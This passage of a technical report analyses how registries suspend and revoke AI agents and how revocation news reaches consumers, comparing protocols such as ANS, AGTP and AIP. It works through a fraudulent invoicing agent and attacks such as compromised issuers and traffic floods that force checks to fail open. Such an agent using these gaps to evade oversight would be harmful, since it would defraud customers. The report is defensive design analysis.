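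For ANS, Courtney and colleagues require more than one monitor, but two monitors that check the same DNS record don't provide independent evidence. If the operator mistypes an address, both will report a mismatch, and the registry will confirm it because the record is wrong. The extra checks protect against a monitor that files false reports but not against the operator's typing errors, which is a good reason to begin with a reversible step.

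The registry can also reduce false alarms by being more selective about which agents it tests. Suppose one in ten agents that customers complain about is bad. If the registry runs the original detector only on agents with complaints, about 92% of those it flags will be bad. This is a reason to let outsiders report misconduct, even if their reports prove little by themselves. But a competitor could organise false complaints against good agents. The proportion of bad agents among those tested would then fall, and a larger share of the detector's flags would again be false alarms.

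### Speed against fairness

The argument for acting quickly is that an agent can do a lot of harm while its case is reviewed. If the invoicing agent sends out 100 altered invoices an hour, it will send another 2,400 during a day-long review. Requiring a second detector or a second monitor adds to the delay, so more customers receive altered invoices.

One objection to immediate revocation is that customers aren't the only ones who can be harmed. In the example with one detector, it would shut down 9,990 honest agents. It would also give competitors a way to attack rivals' agents, since anyone who learned what triggers the detector could try to set it off.

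Defenders of speed can answer that the registry should suspend first and investigate later. A suspension stops the fraudulent invoices, and the registry can lift it if the accusation turns out to be false. This is a strong reply, but a suspension can still harm an innocent supplier. A small supplier that can't send invoices for two weeks may be unable to pay its staff, and some of its customers may have found another supplier by the time the registry clears it. If nobody investigates, the suspension has the same effect as a revocation.

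A time limit on suspension helps but isn't enough on its own, because AgentMesh's 15-minute quarantine releases guilty and innocent agents alike. It makes more sense to allow a short suspension on modest evidence, require a person to review the case before the suspension ends, and demand much stronger evidence for permanent revocation. ANS's suppression step comes closest to this, but it only hides the agent from searches and isn't a response to misconduct.

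Acting quickly on evidence is also dangerous when its source has been compromised. An attacker who takes over an AGTP issuer can give any score to any agent under its authority, so the attacker could ruin an honest agent's score or give a fraudulent agent a nearly perfect one. Hood says the protocol can't prevent this. He suggests that consumers use scores from several independent issuers and that issuers record their scores in a transparency log, but he leaves the rules for combining scores to a later version.

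Those rules will involve a difficult choice between guarding against a compromised issuer and acting on an honest issuer's early warning. Suppose two issuers give the invoicing agent 0.90 and a third gives it 0.00. A consumer that takes the middle score gets 0.90, which protects it if the third issuer is compromised. But if the third issuer is honest and is the first to discover the fraud, the consumer ignores the only correct warning until another issuer discovers it too. Any rule that requires agreement has this drawback, including the one for ANS monitors.

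A compromised registry is worse, because it can change an agent's state directly. In ANS, the same company may run both the registry and the log, so an attacker who took over that company could forge a revocation with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose regularly publishing fingerprints of the log on an outside ledger. This would help investigators by making the forged entry hard to backdate or erase later, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had done anything wrong.

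### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

A wrongly accused operator needs to see the evidence and put its case to someone who can restore the agent. The published designs provide parts of this process.

ANS handles evidence well because the monitors' reports are public and include proof. If the problem is a mistyped DNS record, the operator can see the correct value and fix the record. But an operator that disagrees with a finding has no way to contest it yet, because Courtney and colleagues leave arbitration to a future paper on governance.

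Hood's draft gives operators no way to contest a score. He mentions disputes only when he lists the processes that credit bureaus already have. In AGTP's more secure mode, only the registrar that suspended an agent can reinstate it, so the operator has to appeal to whoever made the original decision.

AgentMesh can break a score down by dimension and show how many events contributed to each, which would help an operator find a mistake like the broken service. In AIP, an appeal would achieve little because revocation is permanent. A principal that revokes the wrong agent has to register a new one, and the old agent's reputation does not carry over. The Ethereum proposal lets anyone attach a response to a review, so a supplier could show that it had issued a refund. The client can also withdraw the review.

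The registry can keep fraudsters from exploiting operator protections by suspending the agent first, telling the operator immediately, and keeping the suspension in place during any appeal. With advance notice, a fraudulent supplier could collect as much money as possible before the suspension. If an appeal restored the agent while the case was pending, every fraudster would have a reason to appeal.

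But the honest supplier then stays out of business during the appeal, so the registry would need a deadline for deciding. It would also need someone independent of the accuser and the registrar to hear the case, and somebody would have to pay for that. In the example with one detector, 10,980 agents are flagged, and even a brief hearing for each would be a large undertaking. With two independent detectors, the number falls to about 1,080, so better evidence would also make fair appeals more affordable.

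## What a consumer should do when an agent is suspended or revoked

On Monday a company's purchasing agent orders $50,000 of warehouse shelving from a supplier, with payment due on Thursday. On Wednesday the registry suspends the supplier's invoicing agent because other customers have reported altered bank details. The company can't tell from the suspension whether its own invoice is genuine or when the agent will be reinstated, but it has to decide by Thursday whether to pay.

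### From signature to decision

The company should check the signature on the invoice, then whether it trusts the issuer of the agent's credential, then the agent's state, and finally how old its information about that state is. The order matters because each check depends on the one before it. For example, the company can't rely on a record that lists the agent as active if a fraudster set up the registry it comes from.

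Singla's AIP has the most detailed version of this sequence. A service reads a token's expiry date before it contacts anyone, so it makes no lookups for expired tokens. It then gets the agent's public key from the registry and verifies the signature. For sensitive requests, it must also confirm that it is using the right registry. The principal gives its registry's address in an identity document that it publishes itself, and the service compares that address with the one it has been using. If the service took the address from the agent instead, a revoked agent could point it to a registry that lists every agent as active. The service checks whether the agent has been revoked only after it completes these steps.

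In AGTP, a consumer can read an agent's state from its signed lifecycle history. A server without a signing key must still record each change, and Hood requires consumers to treat the unsigned records as unverified. Someone could have forged an unverified suspension to disrupt the supplier's business. But holding a payment for an hour while someone phones the supplier does much less harm than sending $50,000 to a thief.

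After these checks, the company can refuse the request, pause it until better information arrives, restrict what the agent may do, or let it proceed. Hood leaves the choice to each consumer's policy but gives examples, such as having a person review a low-scoring agent's requests or granting the agent fewer permissions. For a suspended agent with an unpaid invoice, pausing makes the most sense. The company keeps the order and the invoice on file, doesn't send the money, and checks again later.

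The company should also record why it held a payment. AIP services return the error agent_revoked when they find that an agent has been revoked and registry_unavailable when they can't get its status. Once an outage ends, software can recheck payments held because the status was unavailable, but a person should review those held because of a revocation.

### Treating a score of 0.00 as "410 Gone"

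In AGTP, a revoked agent gets code 410 and a suspended agent gets code 503. Hood forbids consumers to try a revoked agent's identifier again. Hood also recommends that consumers treat a trust score of 0.00 as "equivalent to a 410 Gone response for governance purposes", although that score can warrant either suspension or revocation.

The advice about 0.00 blurs this distinction. Suppose the invoicing agent's score falls to 0.00 on Wednesday, the registrar suspends it, and investigators find on Friday that a faulty detector caused the drop. The registrar reinstates the agent and the issuer raises its score to 0.70. A company that treated 0.00 exactly like 410 would have removed the agent from its records on Wednesday and stopped checking on it, so it would never learn of the correction.

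A better reading of the phrase "for governance purposes" is that a consumer can refuse an agent with a score of 0.00, just as it would a revoked one, but keep the agent's record and check again later. Only an actual revocation would justify permanently abandoning the identifier.

Code 503 is ambiguous too, because an AGTP server also sends it when a system is temporarily unavailable. Much ordinary software responds to 503 by waiting and trying again, so the purchasing agent might resume business with a reinstated supplier without anyone at the company hearing about the fraud review. The company can avoid this by having its software read the lifecycle history of the supplier's agent whenever it gets a 503. The history shows whether the registrar suspended the agent and should also give the reason.

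### How fresh a score has to be

Hood recommends maximum ages for trust scores and also recommends that issuers refresh scores at least every 5 minutes for agents that buy things or delegate elevated authority. The last column below shows how much of the time an issuer that does this would have a fresh enough score.

| Operation | Recommended maximum age | Share of the time a score is fresh enough |
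|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | 24 hours | 100% |
| Actions with no outside effect | 1 hour | 100% |
| Actions with an outside effect, such as writing data | 5 minutes | 100% |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute | 20% |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds | 10% |

The two recommendations don't fit together well. If the issuer computes one score at 12:00:00 and the next at 12:05:00, a consumer with a 30-second limit can use the first score until 12:00:30 and then has no usable score for four and a half minutes. A purchasing agent that arrives at a random moment has a one in ten chance of finding one, and its average wait is about two minutes.

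An issuer could close the gap by refreshing scores every 30 seconds instead of every 5 minutes, but with a million agents it would have to sign about 33,000 scores a second instead of 3,300. Computing a score only when a consumer asks for one might take less work, and Hood lets the issuer choose how to publish scores. If issuers do neither, many consumers will probably loosen the purchase limit to 5 minutes.

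The age limit causes a more serious problem when the old score is a bad one. Under Hood, before using a score, a consumer must verify the issuer's signature and check that the score is between 0 and 1, that the issuer is one it recognises, and that the score is recent enough. If any check fails, the consumer must not use the score to decide what the agent may do, even if the score is low.

Suppose the issuer gives the invoicing agent a score of 0.00 at 10:00 and then goes offline. By 10:01 the purchasing agent must disregard that score when it decides whether to pay. It then has no usable score for the invoicing agent, and a company that trusts unscored agents by default would send the money. The advice to treat 0.00 like 410 doesn't prevent this, because it is only a recommendation, while the ban on using old scores is a requirement.

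The age limit is there to stop an agent from presenting an old good score after its behaviour has got worse. There is less reason to discard old bad scores, since an agent doesn't become trustworthy just because its issuer has published nothing new. But if bad scores counted forever, a competitor could keep showing customers a 0.00 that the issuer had since corrected.

The warning would be better placed in the agent's lifecycle state, which lasts until someone changes it, so an issuer that gives an agent 0.00 should also ask the registrar to suspend it. Hood requires consumers that need strict enforcement of revocations to check the agent's lifecycle history before relying on an exchange with it.

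### When the registry doesn't answer

AIP services fail closed, meaning they refuse a request when they can't check whether the agent has been revoked. Singla classifies a token by its riskiest permission, so a token with nine harmless permissions and one sensitive permission counts as sensitive. For a sensitive request, the service must ask the registry every time and refuse if the registry is unreachable. For a low-risk request, it can use a downloaded revocation list for up to 15 minutes, after which it must refuse if it can't get a new list. In a complete outage, the service may have to refuse low-risk requests sooner, because it also needs the agent's public key and list of permissions from the registry to validate them.

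ANS consumers fail open, at least in part. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check. Silver adds DANE, which compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the agent's DNS records. Gold adds proof from the transparency log. If the log is unreachable, the consumer drops from Gold to Silver and records the downgrade. DANE requires signed DNS records, so for domains without them the consumer drops to Bronze.

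These weaker checks are a poor substitute for a status check. Bronze and Silver examine only the shared server certificate, so both can succeed for a version that the registry revoked yesterday. An agent can also carry a receipt from the log, which consumers can verify without contacting anyone, but it proves only that the registration entered the log. A receipt from March would still verify in July even if the registry had revoked the agent in June.

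The main argument for failing open is that outages happen and most agents are honest. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 99.9% uptime for the registry. A log with the same uptime would be down for almost nine hours a year, and a consumer that fails closed could not pay anyone during those hours. A fault at one log would interrupt business for every company that relies on it.

The argument against failing open is that attackers can cause outages. A thief who has a revoked agent's key could flood the log with traffic, or block one company's connection to it, and consumers that fail open might then accept the agent again. The record of the downgrade would help the company find a payment the agent made, but by then the money might be unrecoverable. If consumers fail closed instead, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could use the same flood of traffic to stop legitimate agents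 from working.

The choice should depend on how easily the company can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do. The $50,000 payment can probably wait a few hours, so the company should hold it until it gets an answer. A hospital that urgently needs medicine may have good reason to go ahead. For cases in between, the company could set a ceiling, such as $500 per supplier during an outage. With 200 suppliers, it could lose at most $100,000 per outage, and its managers can decide whether to accept that.

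If a consumer can't reach the service that publishes an issuer's keys, Hood treats the agent as less well verified instead of rejecting it outright. This usually means narrower permissions. The same approach could work for a missing status check, as long as the narrower permissions exclude payments.

### Orders and sessions already under way

The invoicing agent was active when the purchasing agent placed Monday's order. AGTP uses status code 458 to refuse a purchase when the merchant is not in the Active state. That refusal would stop a new order on Wednesday, but it doesn't cancel Monday's. The order is an agreement with the supplier, not with its software, so the company may still owe the money, depending on the contract and local law.

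The company should hold the payment, keep the order open, and phone the supplier on a number it had before the trouble began, because a thief who altered the bank details on the invoice could have altered the phone number too. If the supplier confirms the correct account, finance staff can pay by hand. If the registry reinstates the agent first, the company should ask for a new invoice instead of paying the old one, which the agent may have produced while it was compromised. If the registry revokes the agent, the supplier will have to confirm the order through a person or another agent.

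The two agents may also have a session open when notice of the suspension or revocation arrives. *AGTP-CERT* (Hood, 2026), the companion draft on agents' certificates, requires the platform that revokes a certificate to notify all infrastructure with open sessions with the agent. The recipients must end those sessions before processing another request, and the target is 30 seconds from revocation to termination.

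The draft lists the events that require the platform to revoke an agent's certificate. The list includes a change to Revoked or Deprecated but not a change to Suspended. If the invoicing agent is suspended, its session might therefore stay open unless the platform revokes its certificate for another listed reason, such as a trust violation. The purchasing agent should check the state again before each payment, even within an open session. Including Deprecated on the list is odd, because the base AGTP draft requires deprecated agents to keep serving requests.

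*AGTP-CERT* has a smaller inconsistency about which sessions to end. It first calls for ending all of the agent's sessions, but then calls for session managers to end those that used the revoked certificate. An agent can hold two certificates during a renewal, so the narrower rule could leave open a session that used the other certificate.

Ending a session can leave an order half finished. If the connection closes after the supplier's agent accepts an order but before it sends a confirmation, the purchasing agent has no record of whether the shelving is on its way. If each order has a unique number, staff can use it to ask about the order later without placing a second one. The protocol described in *MFP: Agent Lifecycle* freezes a quarantined agent's channels but preserves their state, which could let the two sides continue from the same point if the agent is cleared.

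According to Ascend's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, the documentation for a commercial system that manages companies' agents, operators should account for unfinished work before suspending an agent, because suspension immediately blocks pending actions as well as future ones. This is good advice for a planned retirement, but if an agent is sending out altered invoices, waiting gives it time to send more.

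### Failed approvals and compensation in AIP

AIP has more detailed rules for unfinished work. A principal can approve a sequence of steps with one signature, in what Singla calls an approval envelope. Suppose the company approves a sequence in which the supplier's agent reserves the shelving, a delivery firm's agent books a truck, and the purchasing agent pays. If someone revokes the supplier's agent halfway through, the registry must mark the whole approval as failed, along with any steps that the revoked agent hasn't started. It must also treat work in progress as failed and, where applicable, start compensation, which means steps that reverse completed work, such as cancelling the truck.

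Before carrying out a step, a service must look up the step in the registry. The service may go ahead only if the right agent has claimed the step and the action matches a hash of what the principal approved. Once the registry marks the step as failed, the service must refuse it. This should keep the purchasing agent from paying for shelving that nobody reserved.

The registry's record may not match what happened outside it. If the bank had already sent the money when the revocation arrived, the registry could record the payment as failed and start cancelling an order that the company had paid for. Someone should compare the record with the bank statement before the cancellation goes too far. Some steps can't be reversed, such as a trip the truck has already made.

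A revoked agent can't carry out compensation steps, the steps that undo its earlier actions. Services must run the revocation check on these steps too, so they would reject a revoked agent's attempt to cancel its own reservation. Whoever designs the sequence should assign the compensation steps to a different agent.

AIP has no suspended state for agents, but it does have one for joint projects, which Singla calls engagements. Services must reject tokens tied to a suspended engagement. This lets the partners pause one project without permanently revoking any agent.

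### Documents signed before the revocation

Suppose the invoicing agent signed a delivery guarantee on 1 July, a thief copied its key on 5 July, and the registry revoked the agent on 8 July. The guarantee predates the theft, so the company should be able to rely on it. But the thief could sign another document on 9 July and backdate it to 1 July, and both signatures would verify. The company therefore needs independent evidence that the guarantee existed before 5 July, such as its own record of receiving it or an entry in a transparency log.

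Courtney and colleagues propose a strict rule for the keys that registries use to sign log events: a key's old signatures remain valid after it expires, but not after the registry revokes it. This prevents someone who steals a key from backdating signatures, but it also invalidates honest ones. If a registry revoked a stolen key that had signed 10,000 registrations, a consumer that followed the rule literally would have to distrust all of them, even if the log could show that most were signed before the theft.

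The reason for the revocation also affects how the company should treat documents the agent has already sent. If the supplier simply closed the agent down, those documents are as good as before. If the agent misbehaved, it may have been sending false documents for weeks before anyone noticed, so the company should recheck any recent ones it hasn't acted on yet, starting with payment requests.

### Blocking an agent locally

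The company can block an agent without waiting for the registry. If its staff had noticed the altered bank details on Tuesday, they could have added the invoicing agent to the company's own blocklist immediately, without having to prove anything. But this would have protected only that company. Other customers could go on paying, and the registry would still list the agent as active, so the company should also report the fraud.

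A company can also keep its block after the registry reinstates the agent, perhaps because it lost money or doesn't trust the investigation. It should record a reason and a review date for each block, or it may keep turning away an innocent supplier for years.

Local blocks also help when trust scores expire. A company that sees a fresh score of 0.00 can block the agent immediately, and the block still applies when the score becomes too old to use 30 seconds later.

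AGTP allows local blocks, because consumers set their own policies. A consumer can also stop recognising an issuer, but this affects all the agents that the issuer vouches for, including the honest ones. AIP's last validation step is harder to reconcile with a local block. If every check passes, the service "MUST accept the token and grant the requested access". Read literally, this requires a defrauded customer to keep serving the agent until someone with authority revokes it. Singla lets services apply their own access policies elsewhere, so he probably doesn't mean to forbid local blocks, but the last step should make that clear.

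The company also has to decide whether to block one version of the agent or its whole domain. In ANS, a block on one version would not cover the next version at the same domain, so blocking the domain is usually safer after a fraud.

### What to do in each state

The following table is the author's own synthesis and does not come from any specification. "Pause" means to hold the request, keep the records and check again later. A company that can't tolerate delays, or whose losses would be unusually large, should adjust the entries.

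| What the consumer knows | Reading public information | New order | Payment | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with fresh information | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Continue |
| Active, but the information is too old | Proceed if it is less than a day old | Check again first | Pause until a new check succeeds | Continue only with steps that can be undone |
| No answer from the registry | Proceed and record the missing check | Restrict to small orders that can be cancelled | Pause, except in an emergency | Continue only with steps that can be undone |
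| Active, but with a fresh score of 0.00 | Restrict to facts that can be checked elsewhere | Refuse, but check again later | Pause and contact the operator | Pause |
| Deprecated | Proceed | Use the successor if there is one | Proceed | Finish before the deadline |
| Suspended | Restrict to facts that can be checked elsewhere | Pause | Pause and contact the operator | Pause and keep all records |
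| Expired | Restrict to facts that can be checked elsewhere | Pause until the operator registers again | Pause and contact the operator | Confirm with the operator |
| Revoked | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, and settle any debt with the operator directly | Stop, and reverse steps where possible |
| Blocked by the consumer itself | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, and settle any debt with the operator directly | Stop, and report the reason to the registry |

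## How the news of a revocation is distributed and how long it takes

When the registry revokes the invoicing agent, it changes a record in its database. The supplier's customers can go on paying until they each learn of the change or the agent's credentials expire. The delay depends partly on how the news is distributed and partly on how long people took to decide on the revocation.

### The exposure window as a sum

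The exposure window has five parts:

exposure window = detection + decision + publication + fetching + ending

Detection lasts from the first sign of trouble until someone recognises it, and decision lasts until the registry accepts the revocation. Publication lasts until the registry has put the news where consumers look for it. Fetching lasts until a consumer picks it up, and ending lasts until that consumer has closed the sessions and dropped the tokens it had already accepted. The last three parts vary in length between consumers, and the window stays open until the slowest consumer has finished.

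In the following example, a customer receives the first altered invoice at 9:00. One company downloads a revocation list just before the registry updates it, and then opens a one-hour session with the agent just before that list expires.

| Part | From | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: a customer notices the altered account number | 9:00 | 9:40 | 40 |
| Decision: the supplier investigates and revokes the agent | 9:40 | 11:00 | 80 |
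| Publication: the registry issues an updated list | 11:00 | 11:15 | 15 |
| Fetching: the company's old list expires | 11:15 | 11:30 | 15 |
| Ending: the open session runs out | 11:30 | 12:30 | 60 |

The total is three and a half hours. An instant notice that also closed the session would cut this by 90 minutes, to two hours. Deciding in 10 minutes instead of 80 would let the supplier's staff save 70 minutes without changing the technology.

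### Downloaded revocation lists

The oldest method is a signed list of everything the registry has revoked. Consumers download it, verify the signature, and look agents up in their own copy until the list expires. In AIP, the registry must serve the list through a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies. A server in that network can't alter the list without invalidating the registry's signature.

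Singla sets two time limits. The registry must update the list within 15 minutes of accepting a revocation, and consumers may not use a list for more than 15 minutes after the registry issued it. Together, these limits allow a consumer to accept a revoked agent for almost 30 minutes after the revocation. Suppose the registry accepts the revocation at 11:00, issues a list at 11:14 from data it gathered before 11:00, and issues the updated list at 11:15. The registry has met its limit, but a company that downloaded the 11:14 list can use it until 11:29.

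Singla may not have intended this, because he also describes a complete list as containing the revocations that are active when the registry issues it. If a revocation becomes active as soon as the registry accepts it, the 11:14 list has to include it. Every list without it would then expire by 11:15, and the longest delay would be 15 minutes. Until Singla clarifies the draft, a cautious consumer should plan for 30 minutes. Either way, the delay applies only to low-risk requests, because AIP requires a live check for sensitive ones.

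Most consumers receive news of a revocation before the slowest one does. If 10,000 consumers each refresh their list every 15 minutes, at evenly spread times, the share still holding the old list *t* minutes after publication is 1 − *t*/15.

| Minutes after publication | Share with the old list | Consumers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 9,333 |
| 5 | 67% | 6,667 |
| 10 | 33% | 3,333 |
| 14 | 7% | 667 |
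| 15 | 0% | 0 |

Five minutes after publication, two thirds of consumers would still accept the agent. The average wait is seven and a half minutes. If the agent sends 25 altered invoices to randomly chosen consumers during the 15 minutes, about half will reach one whose list is still out of date.

AIP's expiry rule makes it unlikely that requests will be spread evenly. Every copy of a list expires at the same second, so if consumers wait until then to fetch the next one, the servers will get 10,000 requests at once instead of 11 a second. A registry can reduce this surge by issuing a new list every few minutes, so that consumers can fetch it at a random time before the old one expires.

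Downloading a whole list reveals very little about the consumer, since the registry can't tell which entry the consumer needs. The revoked agents have less privacy, because anyone can read AIP's complete list, which contains each signed revocation in full, including the reason. These full entries also make the list large. At an assumed 500 bytes each, 10,000 revocations would take up 5 MB, and 10,000 consumers fetching that every 15 minutes would download 4.8 TB a day. Singla lets registries split a list into segments, while other standards shrink the entries.

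### Compact status lists

A compact status list replaces each entry with a single bit. Each credential an issuer signs includes the web address of a list and a position on that list, such as 94,567. The bit at that position is 0 while the credential is good and becomes 1 when the issuer revokes it. The issuer compresses the row of bits, signs it and publishes it. A consumer downloads the list, checks the signature and reads the bit at the credential's position.

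Two standards bodies have documents on this method. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, wrote the version for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, wrote the IETF's version, which covers more kinds of token. Looker and colleagues compare the size of their list with that of a compressed list of identifiers. Their figures for a million credentials, without signatures and other packaging, include these:

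| Share revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

The status list is largest when half the credentials are revoked, because a random mix of ones and zeros hardly compresses. In the second row, the registry has revoked 10,000 credentials, as in the AIP example. The same 10,000 consumers on the same schedule would download about 13 GB a day instead of 4.8 TB.

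Long lists also protect privacy, because the publisher sees a consumer fetch the list but not which bit it reads. Longley and colleagues require at least 131,072 positions for this reason, which take up 16 KB before compression and a few hundred bytes afterwards if the issuer has revoked only a few credentials. But an issuer could defeat this protection by giving every agent its own list and watching who downloads it. Looker and colleagues note that a consumer that sees many credentials could notice the suspicious number of lists.

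The privacy of the agent's operator is harder to protect. Anyone who has seen a credential can save its position in the status list and keep reading that bit for as long as the list exists. Looker and colleagues warn that a separate value for "suspended" reveals more than validity alone. A competitor that once received an invoice from the supplier's agent could learn each time the agent went under review. They suggest that issuers consider revoking and reissuing credentials instead, but this loses the easy reinstatement that makes suspension useful.

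Longley and colleagues also allow one party to sign the credential and another to publish its status. This could help with the fraudulent supplier, whose credential no outsider can revoke under AIP's rules. If the supplier's credential pointed to a list controlled by an independent registry, the registry could revoke it without the supplier's consent. The supplier would have to name that list at the start, so customers would need to insist on it before doing business.

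A compact list can be as out of date as a long one. In the IETF version, the publisher can give both a refresh interval and a final expiry time. With an interval of 15 minutes and an expiry after 12 hours, consumers normally learn of a revocation within 15 minutes, but one that can't reach the publisher may keep using its copy until the 12 hours are up. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the interval from the moment of download, which spreads out the requests. For critical uses, consumers can count from the moment the list was issued, which gives them fresher news but makes them all send requests at the same time. In the W3C version, the refresh interval is optional and has no default. The sample list that Longley and colleagues print has neither an interval nor an end date, so a consumer would have to choose its own limit.

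### Live status checks

In a live status check, the consumer queries the registry about one agent just before acting. Under AIP, the purchasing agent sends the invoicing agent's identifier, the registry responds from its current records, and the purchasing agent must not reuse the response for its next request. The registry has to update its records in the same step that accepts a revocation, so publication adds no delay. Fetching the status takes one network exchange. A consumer that queries a copy of the registry may get a slightly older answer, because AIP gives copies up to 45 seconds to update.

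The number of live checks grows with the amount of business, while the number of list downloads is the same on quiet and busy days. For 10,000 consumers, the requests come to:

| Method | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| New list every 15 minutes | 11 |
| New list every 30 seconds | 333 |
| Live check, one transaction per consumer per hour | 3 |
| Live check, one transaction per consumer per minute | 167 |
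| Live check, one transaction per consumer per second | 10,000 |

Below four transactions an hour, a consumer makes fewer requests with live checks than by fetching a list every 15 minutes. But each live check puts more load on the registry, which has to answer it from current data, while any server in a delivery network can hand out a copy of the list. For a sensitive request, AIP also requires the consumer to fetch the current permissions of every agent in the chain that passed the authority down. With three agents in the chain, one payment takes at least four requests, and the 167 requests a second in the table become 667.

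Live checks are the worst method for privacy. Longley and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a digital driving licence at a bar. If the bar checks that one licence with its issuer, the issuer learns where the holder was and when. A registry could similarly work out which companies buy from the supplier, how often, and in which months. A consumer that relies only on live checks also has no other way to check status when the registry is down, so it has to choose between refusing and proceeding in every outage.

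### Push notices

With push notices, the registry contacts consumers as soon as it revokes an agent. This service is optional in AIP. A company subscribes by registering a web address, listing the agents or principals it wants to hear about, and giving the registry a shared secret. The registry must start sending the notice to each subscriber within 5 seconds of accepting a revocation. The company checks both the registry's signature and a code made with the shared secret, because a forged notice could shut out an honest supplier.

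The 5-second limit applies to the start of the first attempt, so a consumer may receive the notice later or not at all. Suppose the company's server is restarting when the registry revokes the agent. The first attempt starts after 5 seconds and times out 5 seconds later. The registry waits 1 second before the first retry, 2 seconds before the second and 4 seconds before the third. If every attempt times out, the last of these three required retries fails about 32 seconds after the revocation. A company whose server was down for 40 seconds misses the notice unless the registry chooses to keep trying.

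After three failures in a row, the registry marks the subscription as "degraded", and the company must go back to lists or live checks. The company learns this only if it checks the subscription's state. Singla doesn't include a regular "nothing to report" message, so a broken connection looks the same as a week with no news. A subscription also ends after 90 days at most, and a company that forgets to renew it stops receiving notices. Singla therefore treats push notices as a supplement to the list. A company that uses them should keep downloading the list and check the state of its subscription every few minutes.

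Push notices put little load on the registry in normal times. If it revokes 10,000 agents a year and all 10,000 consumers subscribe to every notice, it sends about 274,000 messages a day, compared with 960,000 daily downloads if consumers poll every 15 minutes. But if an attack forces the registry to revoke 1,000 agents at once, each with its own notice, it has to send 10 million messages and would need to start 2 million a second to meet the limit.

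Subscribers also need a relationship with the registry beforehand. An AIP registry must refuse a subscription covering all agents unless its policy authorises the subscriber, and it must refuse subscriptions to particular agents the subscriber has no authority to observe. A company that receives its first invoice from an unknown supplier can't have subscribed to news about that supplier's agent. It could do a live check on first contact and then subscribe, if the registry allows it.

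Large companies already have a standard for such notices, though it was not written for agent registries. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for identity standards, approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which carries security messages between systems, and a companion standard, CAEP. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define the CAEP messages in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* and intend them for access by "human or robotic users". One message reports that a session has been revoked, so it addresses the last part of the exposure window, which AIP's notices about agents leave to the consumer.

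Both standards assume that sender and recipient have agreed to cooperate, and products must also implement the same parts of them. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025), developers first tested their products together against the final versions in October 2025. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features for handling revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in device compliance. The profile was not final in September 2026, when the working group agreed to revise it and restart the review, according to an update to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

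### Credentials that expire quickly

An issuer can avoid most of the distribution problem by giving agents credentials that last only a few minutes and refusing to renew them after a revocation. The consumer only has to check the expiry time against a clock. It does this without contacting anyone, so no one else learns which agents it deals with. The revocation takes effect, at the latest, when the agent's last credential expires. GDP Labs recommends short lifetimes for its tokens because its revocation stops only new grants of authority.

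Short-lived credentials require the issuer to sign replacements constantly, whether or not it revokes anyone. With 100,000 agents, it signs about 28 credentials a second if each lasts an hour and 333 if each lasts five minutes. If the issuer is down for longer than a credential lasts, every honest agent also has to stop because it can't renew.

Short lifetimes help much less in AIP, because AIP agents sign their own tokens. A token lasts at most an hour for low-risk requests and five minutes for sensitive ones, but the agent can sign a new one with its private key at any time, and so can a thief who has copied the key. The thief's access ends when a consumer learns of the revocation or when the underlying grant of authority expires, and a grant can last a year.

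The supplier could set the grant to expire after five minutes, the shortest time that Singla allows, but a person has to approve each grant from a human principal, and doing that every five minutes is impractical. A more practical option is for the supplier to give a long grant to a well-protected office agent, which gives the invoicing agent a new short grant every hour. AIP doesn't require human approval for these short grants. If somebody steals the invoicing agent's key, the office agent stops renewing the grant, and the thief is locked out within an hour, even at consumers that never receive news of the theft.

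### Transparency logs and the slowest path in ANS

In ANS, news of a revocation also travels through the transparency log. A consumer can query the log about a single agent, which works like a live check with a proof attached and likewise reveals which agent the consumer is checking. The consumer can also subscribe to the feed of all logged events and keep its own record of every agent's state, so the feed's operator can't tell which agents it is interested in. At the registry's target capacity of 1,000 registrations an hour, a subscriber would receive 24,000 registration events a day, plus renewals and revocations.

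A feed can lose messages just as push notices can, but a feed's subscriber can detect the gap because the log regularly publishes a signed checkpoint that includes the number of entries. If a subscriber has processed 9,998 events and the checkpoint lists 10,000, it can detect that two are missing and fetch them before its next payment.

Courtney and colleagues give performance targets for the different routes, but nobody has published measurements that show a registry meeting them.

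| Route | Target or example value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Median under 500 milliseconds to seal an entry, under 5 seconds for a batch | The wait for the next signed checkpoint and for the consumer to look |
| Status of the identity certificate | Under 5 minutes | How long the consumer keeps an old answer |
| DNS records | Kept for 1 hour in the sample records | How long the operator takes to delete them |
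| Monitors that look for DNS changes | Under 24 hours | The registry's own check and its response |

The first three routes carry news of a revocation, while the monitors belong to the detection part of the sum. The server certificate has no target because a public authority outside ANS handles its revocation.

Suppose the registry revokes the invoicing agent at 11:00. A company that checks the log a few seconds later should see the change. A second company checks the identity certificate at 11:04, just before the new status appears, and keeps the answer for an hour, so it accepts the agent until 12:04. A third relies on DNS. The supplier's staff delete the records at 11:20, but that company's DNS server fetched them at 11:19 and keeps them until 12:19. If the supplier has another active version at the same address, the shared record stays in place and the third company may not learn of the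 revocation through DNS.

A company that checks all three routes, and refuses the agent if any of them shows a revocation, learns of the revocation from the fastest route, as long as that route is working. If the company falls back to DNS when the log is unreachable, as ANS permits, its longest delay is the DNS delay of 79 minutes. A company should therefore plan for the delay of the slowest route it is willing to rely on alone.

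The log proposed in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) is less useful for urgent news. It must accept entries for suspensions, reinstatements and revocations, but Hood describes it as a way to audit events afterwards. A consumer can look up an entry's receipt if it already has the entry's hash, but none of the listed operations returns the latest entry about a given agent. To learn of a suspension, the consumer has to read the lifecycle history kept by the agent's server.

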